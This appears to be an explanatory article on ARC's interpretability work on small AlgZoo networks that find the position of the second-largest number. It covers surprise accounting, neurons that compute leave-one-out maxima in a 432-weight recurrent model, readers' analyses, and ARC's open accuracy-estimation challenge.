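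where p and q are positive and differ from sector to sector. In four sectors, it is enough to know which of the two is larger to prove that the model always answers correctly. The other two sectors contain the line where both numbers are equal, so there p and q need to match. They do, to within about 1 part in 2,048. Mistakes occur only when the numbers are closer than that, which covers about one 13,000th of the circle and agrees closely with the measured error rate.

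ARC's surprise accounting for this explanation comes to about 40 bits:

| Fact checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in A is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of p and q is larger in four sectors | 4 |
| Near-equality of p and q in two sectors | 22 |

ARC finds it plausible that training used about as many bits, since it probably had to make p and q nearly equal. The estimate also beats sampling, which would need tens of thousands of lists to be as precise.

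ARC did not consider checking every region an adequate explanation of the 32-weight model. George Robinson and Hilton wrote separate notes on how approximate symmetries in the weights make many of the checks unnecessary. Hilton's notes give two estimates that require different amounts of computation. ARC reports that it could roughly match the efficiency of sampling, but it is less certain that it fully understood the model.

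### Leave-one-out maxima in the 432-weight model

Checking regions one by one is infeasible for ten numbers. Sixteen ReLUs over ten steps allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ on-off patterns. Most of them can't occur, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of steps. At 32 bits per weight, the whole model takes 13,824 bits. An explanation that checked one even-chance fact in each of 14,000 regions would take 14,000 bits, which is more than the model itself.

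ARC instead looked for quantities that single neurons compute. Neurons 2 and 4 work almost independently of the others. At each step, neuron 2 stores the sum of both neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 subtracts that sum from the new number. Their values always add up to the running maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number raised that maximum.

Neuron 7 does the opposite subtraction, taking the new number away from the previous sum. Neuron 6 takes it away from neuron 2's previous value alone. If the weights followed this description exactly, a list that began 5, 3, 8, 1, 6 would produce these values:

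| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

After the network reads the 1, neuron 7 holds 8 − 1 = 7, the distance from the newest number up to the maximum. Neuron 6 computes the same distance but leaves out the previous number, the 8, so it holds 5 − 1 = 4. The two neurons differ only when the previous number is the maximum, and their difference, here 7 − 4 = 3, is the maximum's lead over the second-largest number. Neuron 1 does the same as neuron 6 but leaves out the number before the previous one.

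Removing a number from a list changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. For example, removing each number in turn from 5, 3, 8, 1, 6 gives maxima of 8, 8, 6, 8, 8. The third maximum is lower than the rest, so the third number is the largest and the number to locate is 6. ARC used this idea to hand-build a 22-neuron network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima.

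Because the state starts at zero, each of these maxima is computed as if the list also contained a 0. When fewer than two numbers in the list are positive, that 0 is larger than the second-largest number and hides it. This happens in about 1 percent of random lists of ten.

These descriptions cover five neurons. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC hasn't matched most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. The descriptions are also approximate, with larger errors for more complex neurons. They therefore aren't enough to tell whether the model should be right on 95 percent of lists or on 80 percent.

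ARC has therefore set a public challenge to estimate this model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and would consider a solution a major breakthrough. Since one estimate can be right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies, much as Wu did. ARC also supplies five more networks of the same design, trained from different random seeds, and a good method should work on those too.

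### Readers' attempts

Two readers took up the model in the comments on ARC's post. Their work is informal and unreviewed. One of them studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, and fitted the signal that each receives from the previous state as

signal ≈ a(δ) · M + b(δ) · max(S, 0)

Here M is the running maximum, S is the running second-largest number, and δ is the time since the maximum occurred. Each neuron has its own coefficients a and b. The fit accounts for 99.2 percent of the variation in these signals (R²), though only about 95 percent on some subsets.

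A formula of this kind follows from ARC's description of neuron 6. The neuron receives the maximum of all the numbers except the newest, which equals S if the newest number is the maximum and M otherwise. The fit extends this dependence on time to neuron 8, which ARC had not described. The reader still called the fit far from complete, because it leaves out ten other neurons and doesn't show how the model tracks the position of the second-largest number. It also only partly explains how the weights produce the coefficients.

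The other reader, Martin Keane, set every number except the two largest to zero, and the model was then right 100 percent of the time. Its usual mistakes must therefore come from interference by the other eight numbers. Keane also found that nearly every ablation lowered accuracy dramatically, which means that few neurons, if any, are dispensable.

Keane proposes that the state moves along a spiral and that the output weights convert its angle into a position. For example, if each step turned a number's trace by 30 degrees, a trace at 120 degrees would belong to a number that arrived four steps earlier. A correction about a quarter as large separates the two largest numbers. It lowers the logit for the largest number's position and raises the logit for the second-largest's, whichever came first.

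Hilton asked whether Keane could use this to estimate accuracy, which would mean deriving the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane worked out which ReLUs are active after each large input and found that the pattern is quite stable. For a known pattern, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so the remaining steps multiply out into a single matrix. There are 90 such matrices, one for each ordered pair of places.

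The eigenvalues of these matrices depend strongly on the order of the two numbers. When the largest number comes first, the biggest eigenvalue of each matrix is between 0.76 and 1.05 in magnitude, so the corresponding pattern in the state shrinks or stays about the same. When the second-largest comes first, the range is 1.37 to 2.91, so the pattern grows.

Keane's formula for the final state contains only the two largest numbers. The formula describes the model on simplified lists, where the model makes no mistakes, so it can't yet explain the model's errors on 4.7 percent of ordinary lists.

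### Why 432 weights are harder to explain than 8,320

The attention models that Gross and colleagues studied have 19 times as many weights as the recurrent network. But the matrices in each model's single head multiply out into tables, and the numbers in a list affect one another only through softmax. In the recurrent network, the first of ten numbers passes through A nine times, with a ReLU after each pass. Whether a ReLU lets that number's contribution through depends on the other numbers in the list.

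Researchers can also ignore more of an attention model's flaws than the recurrent network's. In the OV circuit that Gross and colleagues examined, the diagonal entry is reliably the largest in its row only for numbers from about 7 upwards. This weakness hardly affects accuracy, because only 2,401 of the 16.8 million possible lists have a maximum below 7. Keane's ablations suggest that the recurrent network has few parts that an explanation could leave out. Its inputs are also real numbers, so nobody can test every list, and the two largest numbers can be arbitrarily close.

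But part of the difference comes from the standard applied. Wu's estimator for an attention model probably fails both of ARC's tests too, and the proofs by Gross and colleagues had a different goal.

In a comment written after the post, Hilton could recall no specific work on these models in the previous six months apart from the readers' comments. He called the progress "fairly marginal" and said the challenge was not much closer to a solution. The candle-mi library now offers tools for removing neurons, listing linear regions and doing surprise accounting on AlgZoo models.

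ARC's public estimation contest uses random networks rather than trained ones. Hilton explains that with trained networks, entrants could fit a predictor to many examples in advance and outperform methods that use a network's structure. For the first prize round, ARC raised the depth from 8 to 32 hidden layers because its own algorithms scale poorly with depth. The 432-weight model poses a similar problem, since reading ten numbers is equivalent to passing through ten layers that share the same weights.
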